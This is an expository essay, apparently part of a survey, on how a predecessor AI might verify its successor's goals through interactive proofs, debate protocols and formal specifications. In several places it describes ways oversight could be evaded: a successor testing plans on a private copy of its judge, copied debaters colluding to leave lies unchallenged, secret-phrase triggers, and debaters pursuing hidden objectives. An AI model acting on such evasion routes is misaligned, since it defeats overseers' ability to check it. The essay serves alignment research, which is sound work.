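Written as a polynomial, a large neural network has a high degree. If each of 100 layers multiplies values from the layer below, the degree can reach 2¹⁰⁰. The protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum avoids working with such a polynomial by checking one layer at a time. It could let a successor prove that the predecessor would approve of a given record, without the predecessor reading it. Such proofs still take far more computation than running the network, but they need no assumption about robustness.

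Sum-check works again in principle, even for the claim that the predecessor would approve of the successor's behaviour on every 300-bit input. The verifier knows both networks, so she can evaluate the final polynomial herself. But an honest prover would have to do an impossible amount of work, so sum-check restores premise 3 only in a case where premise 4 fails.

A language model's verdict can depend on the wording of the question and on random choices made while it writes, so the predecessor must fix both in advance and specify them in the claim along with the model's weights. If the model searches the web or consults a person before deciding, part of the computation is an oracle again.

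### A sound proof of a mistaken verdict

Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only what the predecessor would say. If the predecessor would approve of a harmful plan because it overlooks the danger, then "the predecessor would approve" is true, and an honest prover can prove it. Spot checks also miss the judge's mistakes, because they only compare the prover's record with the judge's answers.

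*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) considers a judge who is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, without anyone knowing which ones. That fraction depends on which questions people count. A judge may make few mistakes on the questions people normally ask, but this would give no protection if AI systems trained to win the judge's approval steered towards unusual questions on which the judge is mostly wrong.

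Wei Dai raised a related difficulty in a comment on the post. Suppose the oracle decides whether programs halt, and the dispute is about one particular program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so they could all be wrong while the oracle stays within the permitted error rate. He also asked how to measure the error rate when there are no correct answers to compare with. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes supply better answers. He also suggested raising the assumed error rate until the method stops making progress and then lowering it a little, which he admitted was not ideal.

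An AI judge may make this problem worse. To prove what the predecessor would output, the successor needs the predecessor's weights, which also let it run a private copy. It could try many versions of a plan on the copy and submit one that the predecessor wrongly approves. Fixing the question in advance does not prevent this, because the successor still chooses its own answer.

The errors may also collect in the judge's blind spots without any intent to deceive. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that when AI agents do alignment research, training concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They are particularly concerned about "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a successor has the right goals seems to be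 such a task.

In all of these protocols, the verifier knows exactly which computation she wants checked and lacks only the resources to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open what she could do if she could not describe the computation. A predecessor cannot describe it if it does not know what to ask a judge about its successor's goals, or how to combine the answers.

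## Debate between two strong systems

If a prover gives one false verdict among a trillion records of a successor's behaviour, spot checks will almost certainly miss it. But a second prover that has worked through the same records, and gains by exposing the first, can point to the false verdict. The verifier then asks the judge one question about that record. If the answer contradicts the first prover's report, the second prover wins. Otherwise, the first wins.

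With an oracle, a verifier loses some of its ability to check a prover's claims, and adding an opponent restores much of it. A lone prover's messages may not reveal its lie, but an honest opponent identifies the false verdict. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that competition between provers makes efficient checking possible even though the main theorems about single provers fail with an oracle.

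### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems, usually called Alice and Bob, receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge then picks the winner, and whatever one debater gains the other loses. The judge also does the verifier's work. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

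If both debaters play perfectly and the judge works in polynomial time, debate can answer exactly the questions in PSPACE, which Irving and colleagues write as DEBATE = PSPACE. The proof starts from the standard fact that every question in PSPACE translates into a formula in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. A small example is "There is an x such that, for every y, there is a z for which 'x or y' is true and z differs from y."

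Alice argues that the formula is true, and Bob argues that it is false. She chooses a value wherever the formula has "there is", and he chooses wherever it has "for every". If she makes x true, she can answer either choice of y by giving z the opposite value. The judge then only has to evaluate the formula for the three chosen values, and finds it true. If she makes x false by mistake, Bob makes y false and wins.

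The same reasoning works for formulas of any length. If the formula is true, Alice can choose a value that keeps it true at each of her turns, whatever Bob has chosen, and if it is false, Bob can always choose a value that keeps it false. With perfect play, whoever is right wins. Debate cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, for the same reason that interactive proofs cannot.

A single prover can also prove any statement in PSPACE, but only because the verifier can evaluate a polynomial at points other than 0 and 1, such as x = 5. In a debate, every variable is either true or false, so the formula can include a human's judgment of a real situation.

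### Narrowing a long argument to one step

A debate can settle a large claim with one small check. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are actually 25. At each turn she has to split the disputed range in two and give a count for each part, and Bob picks the part he disputes.

| Range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two parts | Part Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 15 in 0–49, 11 in 50–99 | 50–99 |
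| 50–99 | 11 | 6 in 50–74, 5 in 75–99 | 75–99 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 2 in 75–87, 3 in 88–99 | 88–99 |
| 88–99 | 3 | 2 in 88–93, 1 in 94–99 | 88–93 |
| 88–93 | 2 | 1 in 88–90, 1 in 91–93 | 91–93 |
| 91–93 | 1 | 1 in 91, 0 in 92–93 | 91 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up, then checks whether 91 is prime. Since 91 is 7 × 13, Alice loses. A false total always has at least one false part, so an honest Bob always has something to dispute. If Alice's total had been correct, she could have given correct counts throughout, and every challenge from Bob would have ended at a true statement.

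A debate about the primes below 2³⁰⁰ would take about 300 divisions and still end with one number. But Bob has to know which part is wrong, and the best counting method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps. DEBATE = PSPACE assumes the debaters can do such work. For real systems, premise 4 fails here, as it does for sum-check.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras define a form of debate in which the honest debater must run in polynomial time, while the dishonest one may have unlimited computing power. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. If the claim is true, an honest Alice must get it accepted with probability at least c, which is above one half, whatever Bob does. If it is false, an honest Bob must keep the probability of acceptance to at most s, which is below one half, whatever Alice does. The debate is doubly efficient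 if the judge's work also grows only in proportion to the length of the input and of a single question to a human, and the number of such questions grows more slowly than the input.

The main theorem for fixed human verdicts covers any computation of T steps that can consult a human. Up to constant factors, the honest debaters need T log T steps, a factor of log T more than running the computation. The judge needs a constant number of human verdicts and l log T steps, where l is the length of a question. The protocol makes no errors.

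The debate works much like the example of the trillion records. Alice writes out every step of the computation, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step against the few earlier steps it uses. With a trillion steps, Bob needs about 40 bits to name one. The theorem allows cross-examination, in which the judge can consult parts of the transcript without reading the rest and the participants can question separate copies of the debaters.

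People do not always agree, so a second version treats each verdict as a probability. Suppose Alice leaves a study out of a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, because its methods are flawed. She has to state how likely a human rater is to see that flaw, say 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

This version requires that small changes in those probabilities have fairly little effect on the final result. If changing each probability by at most ε can change the result's probability by Kε, the number of verdicts needed grows as K². With the constants in the published proof, even K = 1 requires about 20 million verdicts on the disputed step. The theorem is useful for showing how the work grows with T, but it doesn't give a realistic number of verdicts for human raters.

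In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (February 2026) asked how little of a debate a judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes down every intermediate result of the calculation that the judge would have used to decide the debate, and the other, Bob, points to one result. The judge reads the position Bob gives, the result there and the two earlier results it depends on. For a calculation with s steps, the judge reads about log₂ s + 3 bits, or 43 bits for a trillion steps. The questions that debate can settle with a logarithmic amount of reading are exactly those in PSPACE, apart from a technical allowance for a short hint at each input length.

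According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a judge must read at least around 20 bits to decide a debate about a million-bit input when the answer depends on every input bit. A complicated judging procedure would require somewhat more. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. How much a judge must read when the debaters are limited is an open question.

### Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

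Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out a complete argument that a human could check, given enough time. But an AI system may reach an answer by a short route that would take vastly more steps to spell out for a human. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that the human version can be too long for the system to produce. The debaters would then have to expand only the disputed parts, as in the prime-counting debate, and Bob would have to know where to look.

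In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano describe testing debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice claims, in a debate with Bob, that a 600-digit number is prime. The number is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that it is not prime, but the test does not reveal a divisor. Alice divides the possible divisors into two ranges and claims that neither contains an actual divisor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without finding a divisor, and nobody has a practical method for that. If he challenges the wrong range, every later claim about it is true and Alice wins. To catch her, he would have to guess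 correctly about 1,000 times in a row.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge, because Bob could explain the fast test and why finding a divisor is so much harder. The judge had no such clue in the physics arguments. To build an argument like those, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts it, argues that the answer follows, and repeats the process for the subclaim. After enough repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to support almost any conclusion.

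The judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Two honest arguments from the physics debates had around 30 claims each with less than half written out. To side with the honest debater on a final claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident. Checking individual steps makes it hard to tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one, because almost all of the obfuscated argument's steps are correct too. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust only arguments that are short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make them fail.

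To argue that a successor never misbehaves, Alice can divide the possible inputs into ranges and claim that each is safe. If the successor misbehaves only when it receives a secret phrase, Bob can win by naming the phrase, but he has to find it first. Even if he has general evidence that such a phrase exists, he may not know which range contains it.

### Prover-estimator debate

Bob has to point to a specific error when he only knows that there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules so that he can state his uncertainty instead, and Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong.

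1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks it is that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a probability for the original claim.
4. If this differs from his earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses in the same proportion.
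5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it, with larger stakes each time.
6. In the last round the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and scores Bob's estimate against that verdict.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims. One of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%, adding that exactly one of the ten is false. These estimates are consistent. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten, when the subclaim is true, and loses 0.9 the other time. On average she gains nothing, so Bob has defended himself without finding the flaw.

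The main theorem generalises this. For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with only moderately more computation can give estimates that she can hardly tell from the truth, so her average reward from false answers is close to zero. The extra computation Bob needs grows with the number of subclaims per step, q, by a factor of about q × 2^(3q). This factor is about ten billion for ten subclaims, so Alice may use only a few at a time.

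The proof shows that such a Bob exists, but it doesn't provide a way to train one. It constructs his estimates by repeatedly correcting every error that Alice could detect, and each correction requires the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody could run this procedure, because computing those answers would take exponential time.

### The stability condition

The same rules can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose a true claim depends on 50 steps, all of which have to hold. A dishonest Bob gives the claim a probability of 0% and each step 98%, insisting that exactly one step is wrong. Whichever step Alice picks, his estimate is off by only two percentage points, so she gains very little. An honest Bob would give the same estimates for an obfuscated argument of 50 steps, so the rules cannot punish the dishonest Bob and reward the honest one.

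Alice can do better if her claim doesn't depend on any single piece of evidence. Suppose the claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. To call it false, Bob has to argue that at least 17 of those 66 are wrong. The chance he gives of a study being wrong must then average at least about 26% across the 66, so Alice can pick a study where his estimate is off by at least that much.

The general condition, ρ-stability, requires that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. For the 66 studies ρ is about 4, and for the 50 necessary steps it is 50. An honest Alice is sure of a reward if her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim. If she has only unstable arguments, she may lose even when she is right. The protocol gives up completeness here but keeps soundness,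 much like Christiano's proposal to reject work that is hard to judge.

The first version, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and corrected it in July 2026. In October, they and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice states an answer to every subclaim. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If she has lied about the 99 studies and claims that 66 support her, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim.

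If such arguments are nested five deep, Bob catches Alice in at least one of every 4⁵, or 1,024, debates. Searching the whole argument would require him to examine 99⁵ claims, nearly ten billion. In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The 2025 protocol guaranteed this only on average, and with a Bob adapted to the particular Alice.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ questions. For example, the claim that the successor never disables its off switch in any of a trillion records is false if a single record shows it doing so, so ρ is a trillion when the claim rests on the records alone. Doubly-efficient debate can still handle that claim because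 an honest Bob can go through a trillion records, though he could not go through 2³⁰⁰ inputs. Debate therefore extends to claims too large to search only when no small part of the evidence can overturn them, unless the debaters find further structure to exploit.

It is not clear how many useful claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) report in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the post that announced the 2025 protocol, that a claim has a stable argument if there is enough independent evidence for it, but they ask whether a human judge can tell when evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for exact claims and debate for the rest. They also leave open how to deal with judges' systematic errors and with debaters who hide information in the subclaims.

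Barnes praised the mathematics in a comment on the announcement, but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. The protocol doesn't solve the examples she started from. She had always accepted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, and thought the difficulty was recognising the honest ones. Irving agreed that the question now needs experiments. Barnes still hoped that obfuscation is rare in practice, or that some protocol can detect when the debaters would have noticed a flaw if there had been one.

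### What the debaters have to be like

A predecessor that wants to use debate has to consider whether its debaters meet the conditions of these theorems.

**Equal ability.** If one debater is much stronger than the other, it may be able to tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Irving and colleagues propose using the same weights for both. Irving repeated in 2025 that the guarantees of prover-estimator debate depend on the estimator knowing what the prover knows, and fail if the prover is a stronger or very different model. The predecessor should therefore judge a debate between two copies of its successor rather than debate the successor itself. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater can beat even a much stronger liar, but only if the honest debater can run the whole computation and predict the judge's verdicts.

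Debate requires debaters who oppose each other. Two copies of a successor may share the same wrong goals, and both may benefit if the predecessor approves the successor, so Bob could leave Alice's lie unchallenged. Agreeing on a strategy beforehand doesn't help separated provers fool the verifier, but a debate judge depends on one debater to object, so an agreement to stay silent defeats the protocol. The theorems exclude such an agreement by assuming that each debater tries to maximise its own score.

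Training should favour objecting, because Bob loses if he stays silent and scores higher if he objects. It is reasonable to expect him to object during training, provided that he tries it often enough for training to reinforce it. There is less reason to expect objections from a system that recognises the one debate that decides its release and cares more about the outcome than about its score.

Debate relies on a debater arguing for the truth. If an experimenter assigns the sides, one debater gets the correct answer but may not believe it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater who sincerely believes the wrong answer could argue for it just as effectively, which would undermine the premise of debate. In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. If they are copies of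 the same system and share a false belief, neither will object. A successor might also not know its own goals, and then no copy of it could reliably argue for the truth about them.

Irving and colleagues suggest that training can produce good debaters, citing systems that learned Go by playing against themselves. But they warn that if both debaters learn to be honest, they might forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and the first to lie again could then win. Li and colleagues argue that their protocol should be easier to train for because, under it, honesty is the best strategy against any opponent.

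In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions with known answers. The debaters did not become reliably truthful, and settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed little. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the strategies training can find, and doubt that scale alone explains the failure. But both debaters were language models with only about a billion weights, and training lasted at most 100 rounds. The estimator also learned from the correct answers instead of competing with the prover. The experiment shows that specifying the right rewards isn't enough, but it is weak evidence about debaters more capable than their judge.

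Debate must also improve the predecessor's judgment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it would.

### What a won debate establishes

If all these conditions hold, winning a debate is good evidence for the winner's answer to the question debated. If that question is whether a power station design is safe, the predecessor learns something about the design, but not why the winner argued honestly. A successor that wants to be released has a reason to win by arguing honestly, whatever else it wants. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even within a debate, a debater can pursue another objective through its choice of arguments while the verdict stays correct.

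Barnes and Christiano suggest that answers could still help. If a system recommends a harmful plan because of the plan's consequences, it knows those consequences. If debate made the system report what it knows, an overseer could foresee the harm and reject the plan. This protects the predecessor one plan at a time, as long as it keeps asking about plans and can still reject them.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists what a developer needs besides debate to draw conclusions about the system itself. The developer needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human verdicts, and evidence that training has explored enough alternatives, since a system could otherwise keep some of its behaviour out of reach of the rewards. Together with debate, these would ensure that training rewards the right behaviour. To conclude that the system has adequately learned that behaviour, the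 developer would also need to keep training it during use and limit the conclusion to settings where no single error matters much.

Handing control to a successor is not such a setting. A predecessor could instead have Alice and Bob debate the successor's goals. They would then have to break "the successor has the right goals" into claims that the predecessor can judge, and the predecessor would have to know what would make each claim true.

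## Stating a successor's goals as a claim to be proved

To prove that a successor has the right goals, someone first has to state exactly what that means. Engineers call such a statement a specification. Premise 3 holds if some specification captures what the predecessor needs to verify and has a form that proof systems can handle. This specification might describe what the successor does on every input, what it does on likely inputs, or some part of its internal structure.

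### Conduct on every input

The most direct specification is "for every input, the successor's output is acceptable". A proof of this would guarantee that even a successor with other goals never acted on them, so its motives would hardly matter.

The difficulty is defining "acceptable" as a formula or a program. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies three rules that are easy to define this way. The first forbids a program from performing a certain operation, which he calls opening the safe. The second requires it to publish the same output whatever the value of a secret bit, and the third requires it to eventually answer every request. The second rule could be useful to a predecessor. If the bit records whether anyone can still switch the successor off, the rule excludes a successor that behaves well only while it can be switched off. A successor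 that behaves equally badly in both cases would still pass.

None of these rules mentions harm, and Pérez-Acle says that his forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm". A successor could follow all three and still do damage through operations that nobody listed. Whether an output does damage also depends on facts outside the program. For example, a bridge design that is safe with one grade of steel may be deadly with another. A specification that covers consequences therefore needs a model of the world, and if that model is wrong, a successor proved to meet the specification can still do damage.

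### Conduct on likely inputs

A weaker specification is that the successor misbehaves on at most one in a million inputs of the kind it usually receives. The verifier can test this without a prover. If three million random inputs of that kind produce no misbehaviour, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. The test misses rare triggers such as a secret phrase, and it guarantees nothing once the inputs change. A capable successor will probably change them itself, by inventing things and gaining influence.

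*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an AI's past behaviour may reveal little about what it will do in a new situation. In the paper's example, an AI chooses between two treatments and tries to get as many good outcomes as possible. Treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%, so it chooses B. Then patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models of the disease fit all the earlier records equally well but predict different results once patients take the drug.

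| Internal model | A before | B before | A with the new drug | B with the new drug | Choice with the new drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | B |
| Model 2 | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% | A |

Observers who have only the records cannot tell which model the AI uses. The AI's goal is the same in both cases, so a proof about the goal would not settle what it will do. The predecessor would also need to know what its successor believes. Past conduct sometimes rules out a decision, and Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for this. The condition is easier to meet when the new situation was common in the old data.

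### Why conduct does not reveal a goal

A predecessor that wants to reason about its successor's goal cannot infer that goal from behavior without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behavior. Any behavior is compatible with any reward function, because the planner can ignore the scores and always produce that behavior.

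Suppose a successor has to write progress reports and always writes honest ones rather than inflated ones. At least three explanations fit this behavior. The last column shows what would happen if the successor kept the same score for each action but learned to choose the highest-scoring one.

| Score for honest report | Score for inflated report | Planner | Conduct now | Conduct after improvement |
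|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Chooses the highest score | Honest | Honest |
| −1 | 0 | Chooses the lowest score | Honest | Inflated |
| 0 | 0 | Ignores the scores | Honest | Either |

The successor with a score of −1 for honesty wants to inflate its reports and fails every time. This explanation of its behavior sounds absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule it out. Reversing the sign of both the scores and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. They also argue, less formally, that a believable account of what a human wants and how that human errs is more complicated than any of these degenerate explanations. People can interpret one another only because they share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot supply those assumptions.

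We can reasonably assume that a very capable successor is competent, which rules out the absurd explanation but leaves other ambiguities. Suppose a delivery robot always turns left at a junction, and the depot is on the left. Its goal may be to reach the depot or just to turn left. Its behavior is the same in both cases until someone moves the depot. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reports that observers can fully determine a reward function only if they know the optimal behavior for it in several environments. More data from a single environment does not help. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even unlimited records of one expert's behavior are consistent with a family of reward functions.

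*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives a general recipe for goals like "turn left". It scores each action by the logarithm of the probability that the agent chooses it. If a successor writes honest reports 90% of the time and inflated ones 10% of the time, the scores are about −0.11 and −2.30. Under the usual model of a slightly erratic agent, these scores reproduce exactly those percentages. They describe no aim beyond the next action, although the successor's real goal might concern events years ahead.

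The predecessor could ignore these differences if a proof covered everything the successor would ever do. But the successor will improve itself or build its own successor, and conduct that was the same until then may differ afterward, as in the table.

### A structure inside the successor

The specification could instead describe how the successor works: it contains this scoring formula and always chooses the available action that the formula scores highest. If the program has a separate goal module, proving both parts would rule out the absurd explanation and show what the successor is trying to achieve.

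Both parts are necessary, since a program can contain a good formula that plays no role in its decisions. *General agents contain world models* describes how researchers test whether a feature inside a network has such a role. They alter the feature and see whether the agent acts as if the world had changed. This gives evidence about the cases tried, not a proof, and a trained network has no component labelled as its goal. Even a complete proof would not reveal the successor's false beliefs or show that the formula expresses what the predecessor wants.

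### Carlson's chain of proofs

Carlson's 2021 proposal is the fullest attempt to use interactive proofs across generations of AI, with each system verifying its successor. People would prove the first system safe and motivate it to develop methods for proving the next one safe. Carlson calls the result only a weak proof of safety across generations, because the field has no precise definition of safety.

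In this scheme, a set of rules controls everything a system does. Carlson assigns a prime number to each rule and codes a behaviour as the product of the primes for the rules that lead to it. In a robot example, 2 stands for trying options in turn, 3 for carrying out steps in order, and 31 for the question "Is task ethical?" A path through 2, 3, 3 and 31 gets the number 558. Because prime factorisation is unique, factoring 558 recovers the rules the robot used. Numbers that are not divisible by any rule's prime stand for forbidden behaviours.

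The verifier picks behaviours at random. The prover tests whether each behaviour's number is prime. If the number is not prime, the prover derives the behaviour from the rules, and the verifier checks the derivation. If the number shares no factor with the rules, the prover reports the behaviour as unsafe. Carlson suggests putting the same questions to several separated provers.

This procedure makes little use of a strong prover, because a verifier with the list of primes can divide them out of 558 herself. The primality test settles little, because a composite number need not have any factor that belongs to a rule in the robot's tree. For example, 2,491 is 47 × 53, and neither factor belongs to one. More seriously, a factor of 31 shows that the robot reached the question "Is task ethical?", but not that it answered correctly. Multiplication also loses the order of the steps, as Carlson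 notes, so a robot that acts before asking gets the same number as one that asks first. Carlson correctly considers the order irrelevant for telling primes from composites, but it matters for safety. Random sampling can also miss rare misbehaviour.

Carlson also proposes a check against tampering. Developers would store an approved ethics module on a distributed ledger, a record that many parties hold so that none can change it alone. Before a system leaves its test environment or gains access to restricted technology, the verifier would compare its module with the stored copy. If the modules work like flowcharts and read each variable at most once on any path, the verifier can treat both as polynomials and evaluate them at a random point, as in sum-check. When the point's coordinates are drawn from a field with at least three times as many elements as there are variables, two modules that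 differ on any input give different values at least two times in three. Repeating the test at thirteen random points reduces the chance of missing a difference to less than one in a million.

In Carlson's version, the prover computes the two values, so a dishonest prover could report the same number twice. The verifier should compute them instead, which is quick for such flowcharts. The comparison would then reliably show that the successor's module does what the approved one does. It would not show that the approved module is right or that the rest of the successor follows it.

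The proposal also needs ethical axioms to which primes can be assigned, and Carlson admits that people "cannot in general at present" describe such axioms precisely. Behaviours that the axioms do not cover might be ethical, and someone would have to add axioms to judge them. If safety can never be described precisely, Carlson expects these tests to make unethical behaviour less likely without proving safety. Carlson offers a simpler standard, under which an interaction is aligned if it is voluntary and free of fraud. But "voluntary" and "fraud" need exact definitions too, and a persuasive successor might get people to agree to almost anything. The proposal therefore assumes premise 3 without giving an independent reason to believe it.

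### What Rice's theorem forbids and permits

Even if the predecessor had an exact specification of good conduct, it would still have to check that the successor meets it, and Rice's theorem limits how it can do so. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. The proof builds on Turing's proof that no procedure can solve the halting problem. For any program, we can write a second one that runs the first in isolation and opens the safe if the first ever halts. The second program never opens the safe exactly when the first runs for ever, so a method that could decide whether any given program ever opens the safe could also solve the halting problem. The theorem covers only what programs do, not how they are written. It is easy to decide, for example, whether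 a program has fewer than 100 lines.

Pérez-Acle asks which verdicts finite evidence can support. If a program breaks the rule "never open the safe", the number of steps it takes to do so is a certificate, because anyone can run it for that long. No system of certificates covers every program that keeps the rule. For the rules about secrecy and about answering every request, no system covers all the programs that keep the rule, and none covers all those that break it. One of his example programs searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It keeps the rule only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true.

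The theorem allows proofs about particular programs, such as the counter that always stays even, and a general method for programs with a fixed time limit, since the checker can run each one until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every such program must spend nearly the whole time limit on some of them. A faster checker would be wrong about a program built with Turing's trick, which runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of the verdict. By similar reasoning, a checker that is right about every program with m bits of memory needs roughly m bits itself.

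The result about memory concerns a checker that works alone and must give the right verdict on every program. It does not rule out verification by a predecessor smaller than its successor, because the predecessor can get help from a prover and can withhold approval when it is unsure. Pérez-Acle describes what remains possible as a checkable list that contains every program the gatekeeper has to admit and none that it has to refuse. A predecessor does not have to admit any particular successor, so a very incomplete list would be enough if it included a successor worth building.

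Hard cases also seem to be rare among ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and methods that never give a wrong answer determined whether the program follows the safe-opening rule in 98.2% of cases. This is only limited reassurance about a successor, because these programs are tiny and nobody designed them to pass a check, while a successor with the wrong goals might have designed itself to pass one.

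### An argument that verification is impossible

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues from Rice's theorem that no verifier of a general AI can be sound, complete and fast. In his view, considering only finite machines does not help, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. He accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the question for any one finite system, though it may take impossibly long.

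This is correct as a claim about one method for all systems. It does not rule out Christiano's policy of rejecting whatever is hard to judge, which remains sound and fast. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also uses theorems of this kind to argue that alignment has no general solution, but it describes them as worst-case results and allows that narrower problems may be solvable.

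In his more original argument, Gumbau Mezquita represents a system's self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and meets some technical conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether its next version will keep the same status, safe or unsafe. He proves this by applying Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its status under this rule". He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate of safety.

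That conclusion does not follow, because the theorem rules out a method that works for every starting program, and a predecessor needs a proof for only one. Let "safe" mean that a program answers every question with an even number. Suppose the rule for self-modification is "if your answer to question 0 is 0, add 1 to all your answers, and otherwise add 2". This rule can make a safe program unsafe, since it turns the program that always answers 0 into one that always answers 1. It also meets the theorem's technical conditions. But a program that starts by always answering 2 will go on to always answer 4, then 6, then 8, and a two-line proof shows that it will stay safe forever even though it never stops changing.

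Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may not apply if a system can choose only from a small set of permitted modifications, and that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question. His examples suggest that a predecessor should ask for a successor that can change itself only in ways that a proof already covers. This would probably slow the successor's improvement.

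He also argues that supervision by other AIs leads to an endless regress, because a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and so needs a supervisor too. He rejects weaker supervisors because a program can behave well on exactly the inputs they inspect and badly on others. This objection applies to a supervisor that only observes behavior on a finite set of inputs. The sum-check verifier is also weak, but it evaluates a formula that represents the whole program, and its procedure is simple enough for people to examine.

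### The predecessor as its own standard

The hardest part is still specifying what to prove. A person who wanted a proof that a job offer best served her long-term values could not state that claim exactly, even with unlimited computing power. An AI predecessor may have an advantage because whatever goals it has exist as code or weights. It can write "on every case, the successor's verdict is the same as mine" without defining good or harm. This is an exact claim about two programs, so proof systems can handle it in principle, as with any AI judge.

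A proof of that claim would guarantee only that the successor's judgments match its predecessor's. The successor could still act on something other than those judgments, so the specification also has to cover its choices. It might require the successor never to take an action that the predecessor would rank below another available action.

Complete agreement would also preserve the predecessor's mistakes. The predecessor presumably wants a successor that shares its goals but knows more, and to specify that, it has to separate its goals from its beliefs. Salib's paper-clip maker, for example, might reject a plan to cast clips because it wants bent metal for its own sake, or because it wants clips and wrongly believes that bending is faster. A successor required to judge as the predecessor does would reject casting in both cases, although in the second the predecessor would welcome a successor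 that accepted it. If its designers gave the predecessor a separate formula for its goal, it can copy the formula without copying its beliefs. A trained network holds more information than its behavior reveals, but its weights are not already separated into goals and beliefs.

### Cases on which the predecessor has no verdict

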